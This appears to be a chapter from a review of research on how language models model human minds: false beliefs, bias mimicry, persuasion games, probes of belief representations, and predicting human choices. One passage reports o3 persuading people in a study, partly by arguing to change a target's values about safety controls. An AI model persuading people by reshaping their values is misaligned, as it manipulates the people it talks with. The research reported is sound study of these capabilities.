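| Claude: humanlike answers to 6 preference questions | 1 (Claude 2) | 3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 4 (Claude 3 Opus) |
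| Gemini: correct answers to 10 belief questions | 2 (1.0 Pro) | 5 (1.5 Flash) | 10 (1.5 Pro) |

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more humanlike, while more data and computing power help models find the right answer when there is one. The researchers didn't test either idea. The pattern in preferences is also based on six questions, and Haiku and Opus differ by one answer. All of these models are now several generations old.

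Still, the distinction helps explain why models don't become uniformly more or less humanlike as they become more capable. A model can work out the answer to a question about probability, but whether to take a gamble is partly a matter of taste, and models learn people's tastes from the training text and the raters. A model that gets better at both will become less like people on questions about probability and more like them on questions about gambles.

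### How a model can copy a bias

The simplest way for a model to acquire a bias is to copy behavior it has read about in people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* by describing people's choices in the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same. In one version, people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests that they really liked Tenits.

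In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount if the currencies were equal, so the choice is no evidence of which currency people like. Both models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and every explanation from GPT-4o treated the choices as a sign of preference. This is like the mistake in the boxed-lunch example, where an observer infers Alice's preferences but ignores what she turned down.

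The models copied people less when copying lowered the expected payoff. In the version where people really liked one currency, copying them affected 37.5% of choices when it was free, but 17% when it halved the expected payoff.

Yechiam and Tarabeih next tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They told the models how people in an experiment had responded to a series of bets. Both models became more loss-averse when given results from loss-averse people than when given results from people who liked to gamble. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference, though a careful reader would trust the larger experiment more.

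Finally, the models read summaries of real research on loss aversion. One review estimated that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and another put the figure at 1.07. GPT-4o's own weight was 1.79 after it read the first summary and 1.04 after the second. At a weight of 1.79, it would refuse a coin flip to win $6 if it could lose more than about $3.40. Qwen's weight was also higher after the first summary, but the difference was much smaller, 1.17 compared with 1.05.

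Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because models copy a bias even from a paper that describes it as a bias. The last experiment supports this only weakly. Its prompt included an instruction to answer using *only* the information provided, so a model that followed the paper was arguably following instructions. The currency experiments had no such instruction and are more convincing. But all the experiments put the information directly in the prompt, and a report that appears once among trillions of words of training data may have far less influence.

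### Which biases come through text

Models most readily copy biases that show up in what people write. The bias from "thinks" appears in how people use the word, so a model can pick it up without reading about psychology. The expectation that a stove heats stew is also common in ordinary writing. Models pick up preferences about gambles too, perhaps partly from human raters. There is fairly good evidence that models acquire these biases, at least for small or older models, although stronger models seem to lose the ones that lead to a checkable mistake.

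Models seem to pick up little of the curse of knowledge from text. GPT-5 showed none of it with Vicki's violin, and the earlier studies of faux pas and of characters moving between rooms found almost none. Text contains many misjudgments of this kind but rarely records what the writer knew at the time, so a model has little evidence linking what people know to how they misjudge others. GPT-5's training data evidently included psychologists' descriptions of the bias, but it neither answered as people do nor predicted their answers accurately.

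Models make errors similar to the curse of knowledge when a user's belief contradicts what the model learned in training. But a one-sentence instruction removes most of these errors, so they look more like a product of training than an inherited human bias.

This division is still partly a guess, because nobody has given the same models both kinds of test. GPT-5 is much stronger than the 41 models that followed the hint in "thinks", and it might ignore that hint too. Researchers could find out by varying both the verb in David's story and whether the test-taker knows where the wine is, then testing people and current models on every version. If a strong model responded to the verb but not to the extra knowledge, the difference in results would come from the biases themselves. If it responded to neither, the difference would probably come from the strength of the models.

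## Stating what someone believes and acting on it

Vicki's violin, like most of the tests so far, ends with a question about a character. Outside the laboratory, people use what they know about others to decide what to say, whom to warn or when to wait, and seldom have to answer such questions. We usually assume that a person who can answer the question can also act on the answer, but we can't safely assume the same of a language model.

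Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behavior to them *functional* theory of mind. Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays Rock, a player should soon notice and keep playing Paper.

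They measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the number of points a player loses by not playing the best strategy:

regret per round = (points the best strategy would earn − points earned) / number of rounds

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, playing Paper earns 1 point a round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average, so a random player's regret is about 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

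| | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but still played about as badly as a random player. It chose the three moves roughly equally often, which is the textbook strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern but makes no sense against one who always plays Rock. Even when told the opponent's next move, the newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24, three times that of the counting program.

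The distilled version of R1, the only reasoning model in the table, had the opposite problem. It played very well but predicted poorly. This may be because a player can learn that Paper keeps winning without forming any expectation about the opponent, so good play doesn't prove good prediction either. However, the model did badly against an opponent that responded to its earlier moves, with a regret of 0.91.

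Riemer and colleagues did not test people, but it is hard to imagine an adult correctly predicting Rock for the ninetieth time and then playing Scissors, which loses to Rock. The mistake these older models make therefore seems unlike a human one.

### Mary and the moldy chips

An opponent that always plays Rock has no beliefs worth modeling. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models can use an inference about what somebody knows. In one of their 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips. Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two possible answers:

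- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes, so the reader has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. The second answer depends on the first, and the third depends on both.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
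|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1 | 99% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 10% or 15% means a model consistently chose the wrong answer. Llama correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mold, but then labeled her unreasonable for buying the chips. Reasoning models generally did better, but more reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem. Setting o1 to high effort raised its scores on the last two questions by only about one point each.

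The word "reasonable" could be part of the problem, because a model might take the question to be whether buying moldy chips is a good idea given all the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with GPT-4o, Llama and Claude, and none of the three scored above 30% on any of them. This makes it less likely that the original wording caused the errors, but the models could still have a general tendency to judge the act by its outcome. The second question doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got it wrong more than a third of the time.

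The researchers also tried several kinds of help. The most effective simple one was to put the first question and the model's own answer back into the prompt before asking the second or third:

| | What will she do? | With reminder | Was it reasonable? | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 83% | 15% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 97% | 25% | 84% |

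The reminder contained only what the model itself had produced, so much of the model's trouble predicting behavior came from not using an inference it could make. The reminder also hinted that Mary's knowledge mattered, and that hint may account for most of its effect. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o and Llama did worse than chance on the last question. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect on any of the three models.

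Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised all three models' scores on the last question, though none reached 40%. It also helped GPT-4o and Claude predict behavior, but not Llama. One of GPT-4o's answers suggests why the reasoning didn't help more. In the story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees her walking by with the toolbox. GPT-4o wrote that a neighbor who knew or suspected there was a snake would keep away, and concluded that this neighbor would call animal control, without addressing whether the neighbor knew. When the researchers combined the reminder with a more tailored request for reasoning, Claude averaged 97% over the three questions.

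Both mistakes fit the curse of knowledge, because they attribute the reader's knowledge to a character. In the earlier result, GPT-5 showed no trace of this bias when predicting where Vicki would look for her violin, but her story closely resembles a classic false-belief test, and Mary's doesn't. GPT-5 may avoid this bias mainly when a story looks like such a test. Consistent with this, three of the models judged behavior somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, another classic setup, than in most others.

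The size of the error is harder to compare with people's. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than models did. But the researchers kept only the stories that all three human checkers found valid, about a third of the original 3,600, so people should find those stories easy. The models' errors go in the same direction as people's but are probably far more common than people's would be on the same stories.

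### Persuading a program

Mary's story still only involves answering a question about someone else. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game in which the player has to change what someone believes. They call the ability it requires *planning theory of mind*.

The player must persuade a "target" to choose one of three proposals, such as policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The player knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The researchers set up each game so that:

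- with what it knows at the start, the target prefers proposal C;
- if it learns everything, it will prefer proposal B;
- if it learns two particular facts and not certain others, it will prefer proposal A, which is the one the player wants.

For example, suppose the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The player, who isn't allowed to lie, discloses that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and the target switches to A. If the player also discloses that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target switches to B and the player loses.

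The target in the first experiments was a program that always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values and the information it had. It treated everything it was told as true and answered questions truthfully, but it never volunteered information. The player could see the target's information and values in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people, who won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but came 11 percentage points behind people in hidden ones. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. o3 won 65% of revealed games but only 6% of hidden ones.

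These scores look low partly because the game is hard to win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are fatal and five don't matter. If a player discloses *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both needed facts come up among the rest. The result peaks at about 7.5%, at six disclosures. In hidden games, o3 averaged 5.3 disclosures. Five random disclosures would win 7.4% of the time, so o3 did no better than random picks would have. People averaged only 2.5 disclosures. Two or three random ones would win 2% to 5% of games, far below the 29% that people won.

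People also asked more questions, about 6.1 per hidden game compared with o3's 4.7. The difference was clearer with the older o1-preview, which typically disclosed two or three facts in its first message, while people disclosed one about half the time and mostly asked questions. o1-preview would therefore reveal the facts that could lose it the game before learning which ones they were.

o1-preview won more hidden games when the researchers changed the instructions. It won 60% after seeing an example of a well-played game. When it had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as many as when it could see the target's mind. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had them and that its main weakness was failing to ask. Models without reasoning training asked more questions after the changes but didn't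 win more games.

People had nearly the opposite weakness. They knew to ask, but they won only 22% of games even when all the information was on the screen, and they kept asking about things they could already see. Some participants won every game and others won none. The players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled to understand the instructions.

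### Persuading real people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. In their second experiment, targets played a role in which they were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, targets used their own values, which the researchers had measured with a survey.

| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
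| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

o3 persuaded human targets more often than people did in every condition, though only the differences in revealed games were statistically significant. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The researchers discarded more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned or surveyed values.

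A player that failed against the program did so well with people partly because people help. A human target might ask which option is best for the environment, which reveals both what they value and what they don't know. In hidden games with role-playing targets, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half of them. Many of these targets gave away what the player was supposed to work out, so the information often wasn't hidden.

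Another reason is that people were willing to go along with the other player. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person could switch to the one the other player wanted. The role-playing targets had also read that they should listen to the other player. Despite this willingness, they virtually never ended up with a worse option than the program would have chosen from the same information, and in 19% of games they ended up with a better one.

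A persuader can also try to influence what people value. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which gives someone who cares about safety a reason to want fewer controls. The program's values were fixed, so such an argument could not have persuaded it.

To see how much these things mattered, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a role-playing target. In hidden games, o3 persuaded the role-playing targets 51% of the time but would have persuaded the program 2% of the time. Human persuaders' success rate would have fallen from 34% to 2%. So people, like o3, mostly won without carefully selecting facts, which is the skill the game was built to measure, though some could do it when they faced the program, which could not be persuaded any other way.

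Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies that tend to work. The results fit this conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that o3 reasons well about a mind described to it but is bad at planning how to find out more. The researchers acknowledge that limited planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner, could explain the difference. Whichever explanation is right, a model's success at persuading someone is poor evidence that it understands them.

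### Games against algorithms

Models look better in repeated games where anticipating the opponent helps. Sohail and colleagues had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play two such games. Every opponent was an algorithm, although the people were told they were playing another person.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee wants to shirk only when no inspection is coming. The algorithm playing the employer tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own past choices would shape the employee's expectations. A good player therefore has to think about what the employer expects, not just what it did last.

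| | Average payoff per round | With a request to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 27 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 28 |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 22 |

GPT-5 matched people, and the weaker models were far behind until the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. A model also did better with Mary's chips once it had its own inference to work from, but here at least some of the improvement probably came from breaking a rigid habit rather than from understanding the employer better. Only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were at chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more. DeepSeek had been working in about 1% of rounds, and the new prompt raised this to 40%.

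The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at three levels of sophistication. In games like this, a level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. People did slightly worse against the more sophisticated ones, and DeepSeek did much worse.

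This is a real advantage, but the conditions favored the models. The models saw a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember those rounds. People had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors and four in the inspection game, while the models had no time limit. Someone with a notepad and plenty of time might well do better than these participants.

The opponents matter even more, because an algorithm follows a formula with some randomness added, and a player who detects the formula can exploit it for as long as the game lasts. A human opponent may get bored, change plans or act on a hunch. GPT-5's results show that it can work out an opponent's reasoning when the opponent follows a fixed rule, but not that it would read human opponents better than people do.

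Even where the scores matched, the play differed somewhat. In the inspection game, the same mathematical model of strategic thinking best fit both people's choices and GPT-5's. Simulations based on that model reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking, but GPT-5 switched in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% in the simulations.

### Beliefs inside the model

If a model recognizes that Mary doesn't know about the mold but then predicts that she will report it, either it loses track of her belief between the two questions or it still represents her belief but doesn't use it in the answer. Researchers can't tell which from the model's answers alone, so some look at its internal activity.

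The researchers' main tool is the *probe*, a simple formula for extracting a piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They run the model on many stories, record these numbers, and fit the probe to predict, for instance, whether a character's belief is true or false. If the probe also works on new stories, the numbers contain that information.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who did this with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Their probes could decode what the main character believed separately from what was true. In Sally's story, that would mean reading both "basket" for her belief and "box" for the chocolate's location from the same model at the same moment, which would be impossible if the model tracked only the chocolate.

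But finding a belief with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe, especially a complicated one, can also compute an answer from scattered clues that the model never put together. The textbook illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Early probes could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activity, but this left open whether the model or the probe had worked out the board. Researchers then changed the model's internal record of the board, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence because it shows that the model's predictions depended on the record.

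Zhu and colleagues made the same kind of change to represented beliefs. Shifting the model's activity in the directions their probes had found changed how well it did on theory-of-mind questions, including types of question the probes had not been trained on. The represented beliefs therefore probably help produce these models' answers.

A 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues, also covered in *Agentic Large Language Models*, found that these representations become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The representation of what is true was fairly stable, but the representation of what someone else believes changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't have mattered. This may be one source of the brittle errors on altered stories. If a model's representation of Sally's belief is less stable than its representation of the facts,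 a small change to the text could be enough to make it answer from the facts instead of her belief.

None of this explains why a model fails to act on a belief. The textbook lists three possibilities: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unless prompted, or it represents the belief but has no working connection between that belief and its choice of action. The reminders in Mary's story support the second possibility, as does the menu that made o1-preview choose between asking and disclosing. Llama 2 fits the third better, since it predicted Rock round after round but its predictions didn't affect its play.

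Separating the last two would take an experiment on a model in the middle of an interaction. The textbook suggests using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, so each hint depends on what a partner knows. Researchers would change the model's representation of its partner's belief and see whether the model's next move changed. According to the textbook, nobody was known to have done this as of October 2026. The experiment would also need a model that can play Hanabi. In earlier tests, an agent built on GPT-4-turbo reached only about half the maximum score, even with added steps that made it reason about its partner. Without those steps, its score nearly collapsed.

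### The same gap in people

Adults have a version of this gap too. In the director game, participants knew that the director couldn't see into the bag, but many reached for it anyway. They could easily have answered a question about what he could see.

People also leave the ability unused when they don't need it. Human persuaders asked the program about six questions per hidden game, but asked human targets only one or two. Moore and colleagues connect this to a theory by the psychologists Apperly and Butterfill that people have a fast, automatic way of keeping track of others and a slow, effortful way of reasoning about their minds, which they save for when it is worth the effort. Skipping the slow reasoning does little harm with a talkative partner but leads to mistakes with the director.

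Effort is a less convincing explanation for the models' errors. People make worse errors when they hurry and fewer when they have a reason to be accurate, but o1 could reason about Mary for as long as it needed, and extra reasoning hardly helped. The models did better when given a cue that somebody's knowledge was relevant. A person buying chips, or watching someone else buy them, doesn't need to be told that the mold can't be seen from outside the can.

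The gap between stating what someone believes and acting on it also differs between people and GPT-5. People are most likely to make mistakes when they have to act quickly and their own view interferes, and they rarely do so when calmly reading a two-sentence story. GPT-5 got many of those stories wrong, yet it did better than people over 40 rounds against an algorithm designed to predict its opponent's moves. Ranking people and GPT-5 on either task would therefore give the wrong idea of how they compare on the other.

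## Predicting choices and inferring preferences

An algorithm that plays rock-paper-scissors follows one rule for the whole game. People choosing between a sure $5 and a gamble are much less regular, so predicting their choices is a harder test for a model. Psychologists and economists have recorded many thousands of such choices, which researchers can compare with a language model's predictions.

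The comparison can be made in two directions. In the forward direction, a model is given the value of each option and predicts which one a person will choose. In the inverse direction, called preference inference, it is given the choice and infers what the person likes. Both require an assumption about how closely people's choices follow their preferences.

### A formula for imperfect choices

The *noisy-rational choice model* is a formula in which people usually, but not always, choose the option they value most:

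P(option) = exp(β × utility of that option) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all options

*Utility* is a number for how much someone values an option, and β (beta) is how reliably they choose the option with higher utility. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option they value more. If someone values a black candy at 3 and a red one at 1, then with β = 1 they take the black one with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

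To run the formula backward, suppose we don't know the person's tastes. They might value black candies at 3 and all other colors at 1, or they might value every color at 1, and we think these equally likely. We then see them take a bag with one black candy and leave a bag with a red and a blue. Someone who loves black would do this with probability 0.73, since the bags are worth 3 and 2 to them. Someone with no favorite would do it with probability 0.27, since the bags are worth 1 and 2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this person loves black is now

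0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73

If they had turned down only a red candy, the answer would be 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. Giving up more candy to get the black one is stronger evidence of liking it.

The answer also depends on the β we assume:

| Assumed β | Chance they love black, after giving up one candy | After giving up two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 55% |
| 1 | 64% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% |

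After seeing one choice, an observer who assumes that people rarely make mistakes is almost certain what the person prefers, while one who expects many mistakes has learned almost nothing. So overestimating how rational people are leads to inferring too much from their choices. More data may not fix this, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. This is one of several formal limits on inferring preferences from choices.

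### Predicting which gamble people take

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five language models on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from choices. For the prediction task, they took 9,831 problems from choices13k, a public collection of people's choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each.

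A problem of this kind might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble's *expected value*, its average payout, is $6, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it, but many people would take the $5. People depart from expected value in fairly regular ways. They tend to take risks for a small chance of a big gain, as with lottery tickets, and to avoid a small chance of a big loss, as with insurance.

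The models predicted, either immediately or after reasoning step by step, which gamble a person would choose. Liu and colleagues then compared these predictions with people's choices and with the gamble that had the higher expected value.

| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | .48 | – |
| GPT-4o, step by step | .94 | .61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | .93 | .64 |
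| Llama 3 70B, step by step | .80 | .62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | .76 | .58 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | .57 | .46 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | .41 | .60 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would follow expected value almost perfectly, which they don't. For GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step more than doubled its predictions' correlation with expected value but hardly improved their correlation with people's choices. It seems to have used the extra steps mostly to find the better gamble. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo made a different mistake. Its answers fit a mixture in which it usually used the stated probabilities but sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance and a 99% chance as the same.

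Asking what one person would choose can make a model's predictions look overconfident. If 70% of people choose gamble A, then A is the best guess about any one person, so a model making the best guess would answer "A" every time. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell only to .85, and their correlation with people's choices was .58.

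A more serious concern is that the prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate. It also explained that participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus and nothing if they lost. Under that rule, a coin flip to win $20 or lose $30 is worth $1 on average in real money, while a sure $1 is worth ten cents. A participant who wanted to earn the most money should therefore flip the coin, even though its nominal expected value is −$5. Some choices that look irrational may have been sensible, and some of the gap between people and models may come from how the researchers defined the rational choice.

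GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at .61, compared with .48 for expected value alone, so where the predictions departed from expected value, they tended to move toward what people do, but not nearly far enough.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a woman or a man of a certain age, or a monkey. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions for the women and men correlated with real human choices at .53 to .55, while its predictions for monkeys correlated with them at .63. GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for monkeys, which brought its predictions closer to what people chose. Its monkey predictions still correlated with expected value at .87, far more closely than people's choices do. The monkey prompt didn't help when GPT-4o answered immediately.

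The pattern extends beyond gambles. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared models with people in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand, and the models' decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's.

### Inferring tastes from candy and electric shocks

To study how preferences are inferred from choices, Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants in the original saw 47 choices that another person had made between bags of candy. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. A second group did the same with sets of electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two reveals very little about a person's preferences because anyone would do it.

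The models couldn't reliably rank 47 choices at once, so they compared them two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons for a full ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at .97 for the candies and .87 for the shocks. The correlations were only .65 and .51 when it answered immediately, and weaker models did worse.

Liu and colleagues also compared both sets of rankings with what an observer would infer by running the noisy-rational formula backward. For candies, the best version of this calculation correlated at .98 with people's rankings and .95 with GPT-4o's. For shocks, the correlations were .93 and .74. GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's than to the calculation's in both cases, most clearly for shocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may share some of people's mental shortcuts, but they didn't test this.

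"Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are" concludes that language models misjudge what people do but share people's own assumption that others are rational. If so, the models' failure to expect human mistakes is itself a mistake that people make about each other.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half needs more evidence, because we can learn little from a ranking about how rational the observer thinks people are. In the candy example, giving up two candies is stronger evidence than giving up one for any β above zero. An observer who thinks people nearly always choose well would therefore put those two choices in the same order as one who expects frequent slips. The .97 shows that GPT-4o and people agree about which choices are more informative, but they could still disagree about how much to trust any of them.

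Better evidence comes from a 2006 study, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which Faro and Rottenstreich asked people to predict others' choices between gambles. Participants correctly predicted when others would avoid or seek risk, but underestimated how strongly they would do so. GPT-4o's predictions erred in the same direction, and probably by more. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices for the 9,831 gambles in their study, so the size of the human error on those problems is unknown.

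### Why people might not notice

If people and models both overestimate how rationally others choose, people will be poor at catching the models' mistake. Suppose a shop asks a language model whether customers will pay $30 for a warranty on a machine that has a 5% chance of needing a $200 repair. The model calculates that the warranty saves customers an average of only $10 in repairs and predicts that few will want it. The manager finds the calculation sensible and agrees. Many customers buy the warranty anyway, since people tend to pay to avoid a small chance of a large loss.

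Similar judgments affect how developers train and test models. Researchers often decide whether a simulated person is realistic by asking people whether it seems realistic, and human raters choose between a model's answers during training. A rater who expects people to be sensible could prefer answers that portray them that way. Liu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why models can seem humanlike without behaving like people. The explanation is plausible but untested, since they didn't ask any raters to judge the predictions. Whether or not raters can see the error, researchers can find it by comparing the predictions with records of what people chose.

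Liu and colleagues also suggest that developers may need different kinds of model for assisting people and for simulating them. An assistant should perhaps meet people's expectations, including that it be reasonable, while a model that simulates customers or voters should reproduce their mistakes.

### Guessing half the average

In the number-guessing game, everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as half. Unlike a gamble, the game involves opponents, so the right choice depends on how rational they are.

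The levels of reasoning from rock-paper-scissors apply here too. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. If the target is half the average, a level-1 player should choose 25, a level-2 player 12.5 and a level-3 player 6.25. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard version of the theory, in which a player at level *k* chooses 50 × *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the target fraction. Endless reasoning leads to 0, and if everyone chose 0, nobody could gain by switching. But 0 is usually a bad guess against real people, who stop after a step or two.

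In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game that psychologists and economists had already run with people. Each model played each version 50 times, with a description of its opponents. All but 23 of the 4,000 answers included some strategic reasoning. In one answer, for a version where the target was two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4o mini reasoned from 50 to 33 to 22 and stopped there.

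The models also adjusted to their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed about 21 against people who had scored low on a test of reflective thinking and about 5 against people who had scored high. High scorers did guess lower in the original experiment.

Every model guessed lower than the students had in the three 18-player games with students for which Alekseenko and colleagues give exact human averages. The researchers conclude that models attribute more sophistication to their competitors than human players do. The HSE University press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* goes further, reporting that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

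The study doesn't report how often the models would have won, and its averages don't support the press release very well. The winning number is also far below what people choose. If 17 students average 27 and the target is half the average, the last player should choose about 13.

| 18-player game | People's average | Best number to aim for | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
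|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, students | 27 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Two-thirds, students | 37 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| Two-thirds, first-year economics students | 29 | 19 | 21 | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| Two-thirds, game theory conference | 19 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 7 | 1 |

(GPT-4o mini's averages were close to GPT-4o's.)

Llama aimed too low in every game, so it clearly overestimated people. The other models erred in both directions. All five models aimed too low in the second game, but only Llama did against the economics students. Claude's average in the first game was almost exactly right.

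A guess of 13 is much too low if the model was supposed to simulate a student, but excellent if it was supposed to beat 17 students. The model could have understood the task either way, because the prompt asked it to choose a number in a game with a winner but also told it that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. The experiments show that the models don't play like people, but they give weaker evidence than the gambles do that models misjudge how people play.

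### The two-player game

With only two players, neither needs to reason about the other. Suppose they choose 30 and 50 and the target is two-thirds of the average. The average is 40, so the target is about 27 and 30 wins. The target is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number always wins. A player who chooses 0 can tie but never lose. Economists call choosing 0 a weakly *dominant strategy*, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does.

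Many people miss this. In the original experiment, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at conferences on decision-making chose 0. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses the two-player game to pick out participants who are good at strategic reasoning.

Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations from 500 two-player games, and it found none that identified 0 as dominant either. Most of the models still estimated what the opponent would choose, and their average choices against students were between 19 and 26. Llama's average choice against the conference audience was 0.88, so it must usually have chosen 0 or a number close to it, but without giving dominance as the reason.

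This error looks humanlike, since people and models both treat a two-player game as if it were a larger one. It also casts some doubt on the idea that these models were simply too rational. They guessed lower than people, as a more rational player would, but they didn't find the proof in the one game with a provably safe answer.

### Reasoning models

The models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step. In the study, this kind of reasoning pushed the older models' predictions toward expected value.

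In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, varying the wording, the order and other details. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at .86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who maximizes expected value. People's choices correlated with that player's at only .14. Ge and colleagues attribute this to having selected gambles on which people depart from expected value. None of the leading models' choices correlated with people's above .42.

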